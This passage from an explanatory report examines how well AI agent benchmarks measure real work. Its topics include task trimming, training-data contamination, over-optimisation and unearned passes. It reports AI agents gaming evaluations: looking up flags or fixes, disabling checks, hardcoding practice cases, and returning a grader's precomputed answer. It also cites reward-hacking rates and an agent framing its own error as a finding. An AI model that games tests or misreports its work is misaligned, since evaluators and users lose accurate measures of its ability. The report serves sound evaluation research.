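Some newer benchmarks keep more of the real job. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes APEX-Agents, for which professionals in investment banking, consulting and corporate law wrote tasks that come with files and applications, many of them irrelevant to the task. AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, spreads the information needed for weeks-long projects across thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

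That figure needs careful interpretation, because requiring an agent to meet every criterion produces low scores even when the work is fairly good. If a task has 20 criteria and an agent meets each one 85% of the time, independently of the rest, it will meet all 20 on only about 4% of tasks (0.85^20). The full-pass rate is the right measure for someone who wants a report ready to send to a client, but the share of criteria met is more useful to someone who will edit the draft anyway.

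The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the headline figure is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. The best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, Import AI (2026) reports. Even this test leaves out part of the real job. The freelancers' task packages were reviewed to make sure the instructions and materials were complete, Epoch AI notes, but real clients don't guarantee this.

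Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, expanding an earlier trial in which one researcher tried to automate his job. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

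Each score is the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee's work that a model met, so at 100% Epoch could hand over the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that supplied a finished experimental design would have scored the data analysis without exposing this mistake.

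In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for two newer models that roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

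A buyer who relied on the index would have expected little difference between the two. The gap may come from abilities that ordinary benchmarks leave out, such as judging which results matter. The choice of tasks may also explain part of it. In a set of 11 tasks, like October's, there would be an 18-point gap if one model fully succeeded and the other completely failed on just two of them.

Epoch's average is also biased in the opposite direction from most benchmarks. Hong and colleagues explain that the researchers dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and that Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once agents master them understates how much of the original job agents can do.

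### Jobs that rarely become tests

This kind of cutting also affects which jobs get a benchmark at all. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They had a language model match a sample of 10,288 tasks to the fields of work and skills in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement among the people and the model was about 90%.

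The tasks clustered in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the matched examples, although Wang and colleagues class 88% of its work as digital. Legal work, which is 70% digital, received 0.3%. The benchmarks also concentrated on two skills, "getting information" and "working with computers", which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job, and largely left out dealing with other people.

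Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since designers favour work with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. If they are right, the missing jobs tend to be the ones with unclear goals and slow or disputed results. Designers also cut these features from the jobs they do turn into benchmarks. An average over existing benchmarks is therefore a poor estimate of what agents can do across the economy, and adding more coding tasks won't improve it.

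The mapping has limits. It counts tasks and ignores how much attention developers give each benchmark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that programming is also useful in many other fields. A match only means that a task relates to a field. Drafting a contract clause counts as legal work even if the prompt leaves out the client, the negotiation and the other side's lawyer.

### Whether a trimmed test still tracks progress

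All this evidence concerns the level of a score. People who want to know how fast agents are improving need less of it, because a test that leaves out parts of the real job still shows the right growth rate if it exaggerates every model's ability by the same proportion.

The main support for this defence comes from METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR measured how long skilled people took over a set of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about an hour. Going by the figures that Epoch AI gives, the curve for that model was close to

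P(t) = h / (h + t)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon. With h at 60 minutes, the predicted success rate is 80% on tasks of 15 minutes and 95% on tasks of about three minutes. For 99%, the tasks would have to take a person around 36 seconds. METR cautioned that its data were too thin to support estimates at such high success rates, but the direction is clear. An "hour-long" horizon doesn't mean that anyone can safely hand over an hour of work.

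METR also scored its tasks for messiness by counting how many of 16 features of real work each one had, such as an environment that changes during the task or a result that a program can't fully score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but their performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. This supports using tests that leave out parts of the real job to track how quickly agents are improving.

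The consequences are easy to work out if the proportion really is constant. Let the horizon on the real job be a fraction k of the horizon on the test, and let both double every D months. The real job then trails the test by

lag = D × log₂(1/k)

If agents' horizon on the job is a tenth of their horizon on the test, and both double every seven months, as METR found in 2025, the job horizon will reach the test's current level in about 23 months. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which shortens the lag to about 12 months. The report also puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score. So even if a test greatly overstates what agents can do on the job, they may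 be able to do it only a year later.

The merge study doesn't refute this defence. METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores did, but it regards this as weak evidence. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Even a well-established difference in points would be compatible with the defence, because acceptance can rise by fewer points than the test score while remaining the same proportion of it. If maintainers always accept half of what passes, a rise in the test score from 40% to 60% raises acceptance from 20% to 30%.

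The rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index also suggests that progress on trimmed tests has carried over to larger pieces of work. Nobody has shown that k is the same for every kind of job, or that it will stay constant. Even the messier tasks in METR's analysis were ones METR could package and score, and almost all of them involved software. Epoch AI cites a calculation that shows how much the choice of field matters. If researchers in the early 1990s had measured time horizons on chess, they would have credited computers with horizons of hours or days.

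A sheared benchmark can therefore provide evidence of how fast agents are improving at work similar to its tasks, even when its scores are too high. It can't establish how much of a job an agent can do today, because that requires knowing k. It is also weak evidence for choosing between two models of the same generation, since k may differ between them, and Epoch's 17-point gap suggests that it sometimes does. Training on tasks that resemble the benchmark would make k fall over time, which is a reason to look for such training next.

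### A checklist for comparing a task with its job

An evaluator can make the comparison with one benchmark task in hand and, ideally, someone who does the job in the room.

1. Write out the job from the first request to the point where somebody relies on the result, and mark the steps that the benchmark task includes.
2. Go through the prompt and underline every fact or decision that a worker would have had to find, ask for or make.
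3. Note who else takes part in the job. For each person, record whether the test removes them or simulates them, and whether the agent loses help as a result.
4. Find the actions that a worker couldn't undo, and check whether the agent can repeat them freely in the test.
5. Put the pass rule beside the rule that a client or manager uses to accept work. If they differ, ask people who do the job to judge a sample of passes, with some human work mixed in and the authors' names removed.
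6. Ask what success rate the job requires, and look up the agent's results at that rate.
7. List the parts of the job that no task in the benchmark covers, and ask whether designers left them out because they were hard to grade.
8. Mark each difference as making the test easier, harder or neither, and say whether it affects the claim about underlying ability, configured performance or performance in use.

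## Checking whether developers optimised for the test

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires a set of tasks, an environment to run them in and an automatic grader. An agent benchmark has the same three parts, so anyone who can run the benchmark can also train on it. METR (2026) says that to keep its own tests from overestimating real performance, it would have to build tasks more realistic than those the labs use for training, which is hard.

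The Harbor platform lets developers turn a test into training material with very little effort. Its makers released Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks, in May 2025. In Harbor's *Motivation*, they say they were surprised to find people using it to tune prompts, run reinforcement learning and record runs for models to imitate. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, presented a single package for both evaluating and improving agents. None of this shows that any lab trained on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

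Developers can legitimately use a benchmark to improve their agents, but they over-optimise when their work raises the score more than it raises the ability the score is meant to measure. This can happen in four ways.

### Four routes to an inflated score

**Test items in the training data.** This can happen by accident. If a benchmark uses bugs from public GitHub projects, a developer who trains on public code may take in the fixes as well. (An agent that looks up an answer during the run is a separate problem, which belongs with the examination of passes.)

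A developer can leave out the test items and still train on tasks that closely resemble them, such as the same request with different names. A search for identical text will miss many of these. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader check for shared passages, near-duplicate wording and similar meaning. It compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. The comparison left out the reference answers, so it could miss two tasks that read differently but have the same solution.

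**Tuning the scaffold and prompts.** Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that SWE-agent's developers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. Such a gain can be genuine, because anyone who uses the same scaffold may get a similar benefit. It is over-optimisation if the scaffold's instructions help only with the benchmark's tasks.

Developers choose which results to publish. Marie compared the launch tables for four models released in the same week of September 2026. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's older model Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Marie attributes gaps of this size to differences in set-up, and warns that a new model may get the newest scaffold and the highest reasoning setting while its rivals appear with older published scores. Developers can also publish scores on tests that nobody else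 can run. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, when the company reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without describing its tasks.

A developer can mislead readers by publishing only the best of several honest runs. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks. Its scores will have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, and the best of ten runs will average about 58%. Real scores can vary far more. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested one unchanged agent five times on 40 tasks from PinchBench, a benchmark of office and computer work, and got scores from 21 to 68 out of 100.

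Over-optimisation is also easier when few tasks decide the result. *How to game the METR plot* objects to people drawing large conclusions about AI progress from METR's time horizons when only 14 tasks covered the relevant range of task lengths.

### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because scores on the original SWE-bench were too low. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some task descriptions left out things the tests required, and some tests failed because of the operating system or the version of Python. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. It released the set in August 2024, and developers soon made it a standard part of model launches.

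By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated and published its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description didn't specify, such as a function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

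OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that failed only those 82 would score 83.6%, so the leading score was already near the limit.

Some models passed problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A good programmer who didn't know Django's history would probably have failed. By lowering the scores of models that hadn't seen the answer, the faulty test gave an advantage to those that had.

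OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the correct fix and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. GPT-5.2 reproduced the central change in one fix from a short hint. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini gave the description and fix for a problem when given only its ID.

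These results show that all three models had seen some of the problems or their solutions, but not how many points this added to any score. OpenAI published examples without giving the share of problems affected, and a model may fail to recall during a normal run something it can produce under persistent questioning. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but didn't report how much more likely.

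On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### What happened to the successors

On the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited these tasks and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and a separate review by engineers found them in 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after five months, in July 2026 by Ganhotra's account.

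The top score, 80.3%, is hard to reconcile with this audit. The engineers said that weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, were the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Another 24.7% had other faults, mostly tests or descriptions that could make a correct solution fail. If those faults always did so, a model could score above about 75% only by meeting requirements it hadn't been told about. The top model may have guessed some of these from the surrounding code, or may have remembered the original fix. OpenAI had earlier found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though much less than in Verified, and Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launch carried a warning about memorisation beside the SWE-Bench Pro score.

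A newer benchmark, DeepSWE, avoids published fixes. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote 113 new tasks for 91 open-source projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects. The agents have no internet access, and the graders check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. VentureBeat reports that, according to Datacurve, these graders wrongly accept 0.3% of bad solutions and wrongly reject 1.1% of good ones, compared with 8.5% and 24% for SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve has an interest in that comparison, but OpenAI's audit also found widespread faults in SWE-Bench Pro.

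New tasks prevent models from relying on old answers in their training data, but they don't stop developers from training on similar tasks, tuning a scaffold or choosing which results to publish. The DeepSWE scores in the four launches Marie examined were between 67.4% and 75.4%, but he warns against treating them as results from a single controlled experiment.

### Comparing public tasks with fresh ones

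An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can write fresh tasks and see how far the score falls. Suppose a new model passes 80% of the public tasks and 60% of the fresh ones. The 20-point drop may mean that its developer optimised for the public tasks, but the fresh tasks may also be harder. An older model, trained before anyone published the benchmark, helps to separate these explanations. If it falls from 50% to 45%, then

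estimated over-optimisation = (80 − 60) − (50 − 45) = 15 points

This assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by 5 points. That can be wrong if the extra difficulty falls on tasks that the older model would have failed anyway, because making those tasks harder doesn't lower its score but may lower the new model's. In the extreme case, difficulty explains the whole 20-point drop.

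Other assumptions give somewhat different answers. If the fresh tasks reduce each model's score by a tenth, the new model should fall to 72%, leaving 12 points unexplained. If they reduce each model's odds of success by the same proportion, the new model should fall to about 77%, leaving about 17 points unexplained. Testing several older models with different scores would show which assumption fits best.

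The older model also has to be free of contamination. Finishing its training before the benchmark came out doesn't guarantee this, because SWE-bench uses fixes that were already public. If the older model had been trained on some of those fixes, its own drop would reflect the loss of memorised answers as well as the added difficulty, and the 15-point estimate would be too low.

Small test sets can make the estimate almost useless. If the four scores are assumed to be independent, the 95% margin of error with 100 public and 100 fresh tasks is about 19 points either way, so the true figure could be zero. With 500 of each, the margin is about 8 points. Running both models on the same tasks should narrow the margin somewhat, because an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks would affect both models' scores.

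How the fresh tasks differ from the public ones determines what they can detect. If the same people write both sets to the same template, a model trained on thousands of near-copies may do equally well on both and still struggle with real work. A small drop in score on the fresh tasks is therefore stronger evidence against memorised answers than against training for the format.

The new model still shows progress over the older one on the fresh tasks, where it leads by 15 points, compared with 30 on the public tasks.

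### Agents that passed the examples and failed the hidden cases

The most detailed recent experiment with hidden cases is AgentSWE, from October 2026, in which coding agents build or improve other agents. In ten of its 25 tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder and a written request, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent gets two practice cases and can submit its work up to ten times, receiving a score and feedback each time. Wang and colleagues then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases.

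In 11 of the 50 building runs, the last practice score was at least 90 out of 100, but the agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Part of this drop is overfitting, meaning the builder fitted the agent to the visible examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. But many of the agents didn't work. Across all the building runs, 157 of the 270 hidden-case runs with a usable record scored zero because they produced nothing valid to grade, nearly always after a crash or a timeout.

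The two causes can also overlap. One builder, the Qwen3.6 model, had to make an agent that analyses company databases. It wrote a 2,073-line script that searched each request for phrases from the two practice cases and then ran queries written for those cases. Its practice score reached 99. On the hidden cases, five runs stopped with the message "Unknown case type: None" and the sixth looked for a database table that didn't exist. All six count as execution failures, but overfitting caused them, so an evaluator who set aside every crash would miss it.

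In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the ten agents with a different model and raised the time limit from 600 to 1,500 seconds per case. No run reached the limit, but 20 of the 60 hidden runs still produced no valid result. The final practice scores averaged 70.3 and the hidden scores 31.5. The results allow a rough estimate of the gap without the crashes. If the 20 failed runs scored zero, the other 40 averaged about 47, which is 23 points below the practice score. Some of that gap may exist because the hidden cases are harder, since they test parts of the request that the practice cases leave out.

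Five other tasks offer a cleaner comparison because the practice and hidden cases came from the same pool. The builders had to improve a working agent on an existing benchmark, and Wang and colleagues kept the version with the best practice score. On average, these versions gained 13.1 points on the practice cases and only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Luck explains some of the difference, because the version that scores best on a small practice set is often the luckiest. But Wang and colleagues also found that the builder had fitted the agent to the practice cases in 14 of the 25 runs. On PinchBench, one builder sorted tasks by keyword and gave each type its own instructions. The agent gained 59.4 points on the practice cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

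AgentSWE shows how an agent can score highly on visible examples without having the ability those examples were meant to represent. It doesn't measure how much a lab's training has inflated a model's score on a public benchmark, since a lab trains on far more than two examples.

### When training for the test builds real skill

A builder can overfit to a few practice examples, but can also learn from them what the user wants. In AgentSWE, agents built without examples scored 0 on hidden PDF-translation cases, while those built with two examples averaged 34.3. For agents that make slide presentations, the score rose from 4.2 to 33.5. With two more examples, the PDF agents did no better and the presentation agents did worse.

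A model trained on thousands of bug reports may memorise common fixes, but it may also learn to read unfamiliar code and find the cause of a bug. Training on similar tasks is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a score.

The best-known evidence on this problem comes from an earlier generation of language models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined 56 models on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for mathematics. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the test's tasks during training. They distinguish this practice from training on the test items and don't regard it as malpractice.

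Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models trained with the same amount of computing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, and both gaps shrank to about half a point. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, the format MMLU uses. This suggests that newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions, and that memorised answers were not the main explanation.

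The proposed remedy is to give all the models the same task training before comparing them. This is a fair way to compare what models can achieve with equal preparation, but it is hard to apply to today's agents because the training would cost far more and outsiders often can't retrain a commercial model. Equal training would also remove a difference that matters to most buyers. A company that wants an agent to fix bugs, for example, benefits if the developer has already trained it to fix bugs.

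Such a buyer mainly needs to know whether the training transfers to new work. An evaluator can check this by changing the test in stages and seeing where the score falls.

| What changes | What a fall in the score suggests, if difficulty stays the same |
|---|---|
| The wording and names in the same tasks | The agent relied on remembered text. |
| The tasks themselves, but not their source or format | The agent relied on particular answers or tricks. |
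| The source, format and grader | The agent learned habits that suit the benchmark. |

Optimising for a benchmark can even make an agent worse at other tasks, as happened with the PinchBench agent. Kapoor and colleagues give the medical example of a model that always guesses, which improves its score on multiple-choice questions but is harmful when it advises on a patient.

The test tasks also need to draw on what the training tasks teach without repeating it. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, puts five training tasks and five test tasks in the same simulated company. Each training task teaches some of the company's rules, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways. For example, one training task might teach that large refunds need a manager's approval, and another that foreign orders use the exchange rate on the invoice date. A test task could then ask for a large refund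 on a foreign order. If a training task had shown the whole procedure, the agent might succeed just by copying it. Failure would be little evidence about the agent's ability to learn if the training tasks had nothing to do with refunds or exchange rates.

How far a skill has to transfer depends on the claim. Suppose a developer trains a restaurant-booking agent on copies of one popular reservation system. This is reasonable preparation if the claim is that the agent can book tables through that system, and the evaluator only needs to try new restaurants, dates and requests. But if the claim is that the agent can book a table on any restaurant's website, the evaluator needs to test it on booking systems it didn't see in training.

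## Checking whether the passes were earned

An agent may pass a task without using the skill the task is meant to test, even if its developer never trained it for the benchmark. To find these unearned passes, the evaluator has to read the logs of successful runs, which are easy to skip because nothing seems to have gone wrong.

### How an agent can pass without the skill

The agent may look up the answer during the run. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, and in each, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors have since published walkthroughs of many of these challenges. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, found that GPT-5 had downloaded a walkthrough and submitted the flag printed in it.

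SWE-bench has a similar weakness, because the fixes for its bugs are already public. Blocking the internet may not be enough if the test environment contains the project's later history. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend but showed no such jump on other benchmarks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, traces the jump to history left in the test environment. Unlike contamination in training, this kind of leak can affect tasks written after the model's training ended.

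An agent can also get a passing grade without doing the task. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a check inside a program failed when certain entries overlapped, and the bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini switched off the check instead, and the tests passed with the duplicates still there.

Sometimes a grader passes an agent that hasn't done the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a chapter of a book. It read the chapter and stopped without writing anything, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks.

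People often call these shortcuts "cheating" or "reward hacking", a term from reinforcement learning for getting a high reward without achieving the goal. Both terms suggest that the agent meant to do something wrong. Intent matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the agent, but CAISI's *Background* argues that it doesn't affect whether a score is valid. If the agent solved the task in a way the evaluator didn't intend, the test may not have measured what it was meant to measure, whatever the agent understood about the rules.

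The agent's intent is more useful for deciding what to repair. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls an unearned pass a "violation" only if the log shows how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. After a violation, the evaluator usually needs to close off a source of answers or protect the grader. Other unearned passes are more likely to mean the grader needs better tests.

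### Following a shortcut through to the score

A suspicious command in a log doesn't prove that a pass was unearned. Shao and colleagues look for three things. The test must expose something that it shouldn't, such as the answer or a way to influence the grading. The agent must use it. And the grader must give credit for the result, so that the score overstates the ability. (If the grader passes an empty submission, the agent doesn't need to use anything.)

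The audit first selects suspicious parts of each record. A language model then compares them with the task's rules, the agent's actions, the submitted work and the grading record. The model has to cite evidence for each finding, and another check confirms that the cited passages exist. In one task, the agent had to write a fast program for joining database tables, and the test environment had the expected results in a folder the agent could read. The agent never used them and wrote a working program, so it earned its pass.

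If the same task also has a score without the shortcut, Shao and colleagues measure the inflation as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score without it. One of their cases concerns a task in which the agent must work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that considered only earlier variables as possible causes scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without this help, so

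G = 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621

About 97% of the score therefore came from the order of the variables. Nothing in the code looked improper, because researchers in this field often make assumptions about order. Only someone who knew how the software generated the data could have spotted the problem, and shuffling the variables would have fixed it.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, 67.0% of the 494 passing runs they examined had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. On AutoLab, which tests research and engineering, 24 of the 36 tasks (66.7%) contained a shortcut. The agent ignored the shortcut and did the work in some of those tasks, so the figure doesn't mean that two thirds of AutoLab passes were unearned.

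No other group of runs had a rate above 21.7%, and five groups had no confirmed cases. For five of the benchmarks, Shao and colleagues examined only runs that already looked suspicious, so the rates for those benchmarks don't apply to all of their runs. In a hand-labelled sample from Frontier Science, the audit caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two that weren't copied.

Scores were inflated by 0.45 to 1.00 in the five cases that had a comparison score, with the empty summary at 1.00. Shao and colleagues constructed the dataset case themselves to test their method, and two others came from another team's account of faults it found while building a benchmark. The cases weren't a random sample, so they show how much a shortcut can distort scores on the affected tasks, but not how inflated benchmarks are in general. If scores were inflated by 0.80 on 2% of a benchmark's tasks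 and not at all on the rest, the overall score would be only 1.6 percentage points too high.

### Low rates overall, high rates on particular tasks

CAISI's review of its own old logs found few unearned passes. It used several language models to flag possible cheating, and people then checked the apparent successes. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that agents succeeded through cheating in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, agents passed by looking up newer code in 0.1% of the logs and by gaming the grader in another 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on a private version of CVE-Bench, in which agents attack a server through a known vulnerability.

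The problems behind these averages were concentrated in a few models and tasks. All the grader gaming that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified came from one of the five models, o4-mini, which did it on five of 498 tasks, or 1% of its runs. On CVE-Bench, several models found ways around the same few tasks. Random spot checks can easily miss a problem this concentrated. If 0.3% of logs contain an unearned pass, someone who reads 50 logs at random has an 86% chance of finding none (0.997^50).

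Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and none of the guesses succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff review the logs before the institute publishes capability results, and that it knows of no successful cheating in those results. An attempt rate therefore doesn't measure how much a score is inflated.

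On some tests, agents reward-hack often enough to change the result completely. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, including in every run of one task. In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program, and it wrote one that returned the answer the grader had already calculated.

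METR suggests that RE-Bench may have had a higher rate of cheating because the model could see the whole scoring program. RE-Bench's tasks were also harder and used a different scaffold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time, so at least some of the cheating wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

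METR has since found high rates of reward hacking in newer models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward-hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

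The same model can have very different violation rates on different benchmarks. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs and compared models on tasks they had all passed. Claude Fable 5 had a violation on 73% of these tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but only 1.5% in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Many of the SWE-Bench Pro violations involved finding the fix in the project's history.

The rate can rise or fall with newer models. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same network access, which may explain some of these differences. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a new model will exploit a benchmark about as often as the previous one did.

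### Graders that pass an agent for doing nothing

Besides examining logs after the fact, evaluators can look for unearned passes by examining the benchmark itself. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 widely used benchmarks, along with testing software and earlier reports of faults, and used their findings to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its three parts cover whether an agent can complete the task only if it has the target ability, whether the grader passes only completed tasks, and whether the developers report known weaknesses and the uncertainty in the results.

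Zhu and colleagues scored ten benchmarks against the checklist, one point per item satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had faults in their tasks, seven in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

One of the clearest faults was in τ-Bench Airline, the set of simulated customer requests described earlier. In 38% of its tasks, the customer asks for something that airline policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, so the grader checks that the booking records haven't changed. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the records unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%. An agent using GPT-4o scored 35%.

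An agent that reads the policy and refuses an impossible request has earned its pass, so not every published score on the benchmark was 38 points too high. But the total score is the same whether the agent refused these requests or crashed on them. An agent that scores 50% could have completed as few as 12 of every 62 possible requests (19%), if it passed all the impossible ones, or as many as 50 of every 62 (81%), if it passed none of them. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible requests would show the difference, though the evaluator would still have to check that the agent had refused for the right reason.

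Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could have scored 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, by replacing the tests, though they don't report that any ranked agent did this. They found more direct evidence of inflation in KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors. When they re-examined programs that an AI system had already produced, they found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. On WebArena, they put the overestimate at between 1.4% and 5.2%. Repairing CVE-Bench reduced its overestimate by 33 points. Some faults lower scores instead, including broken web-page checks in the OSWorld benchmark.

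An evaluator can catch the crudest faults by running an agent that does nothing and investigating every task it passes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, in which an empty patch failed all 642 tasks. This kind of check won't catch graders that accept half-finished work. In one of the original tasks, the agent had to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything could pass. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks because their tests were too weak.

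### Whether a success by any route shows ability

Some people would object to calling these passes unearned, because employers usually care about results and a programmer who finds an existing fix online saves everyone time. On this view, an agent that finds an unexpected route to a pass has shown initiative, and penalizing it would make the test unrealistic. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* accepts part of this argument, saying that for some tasks, full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure what a model can do.

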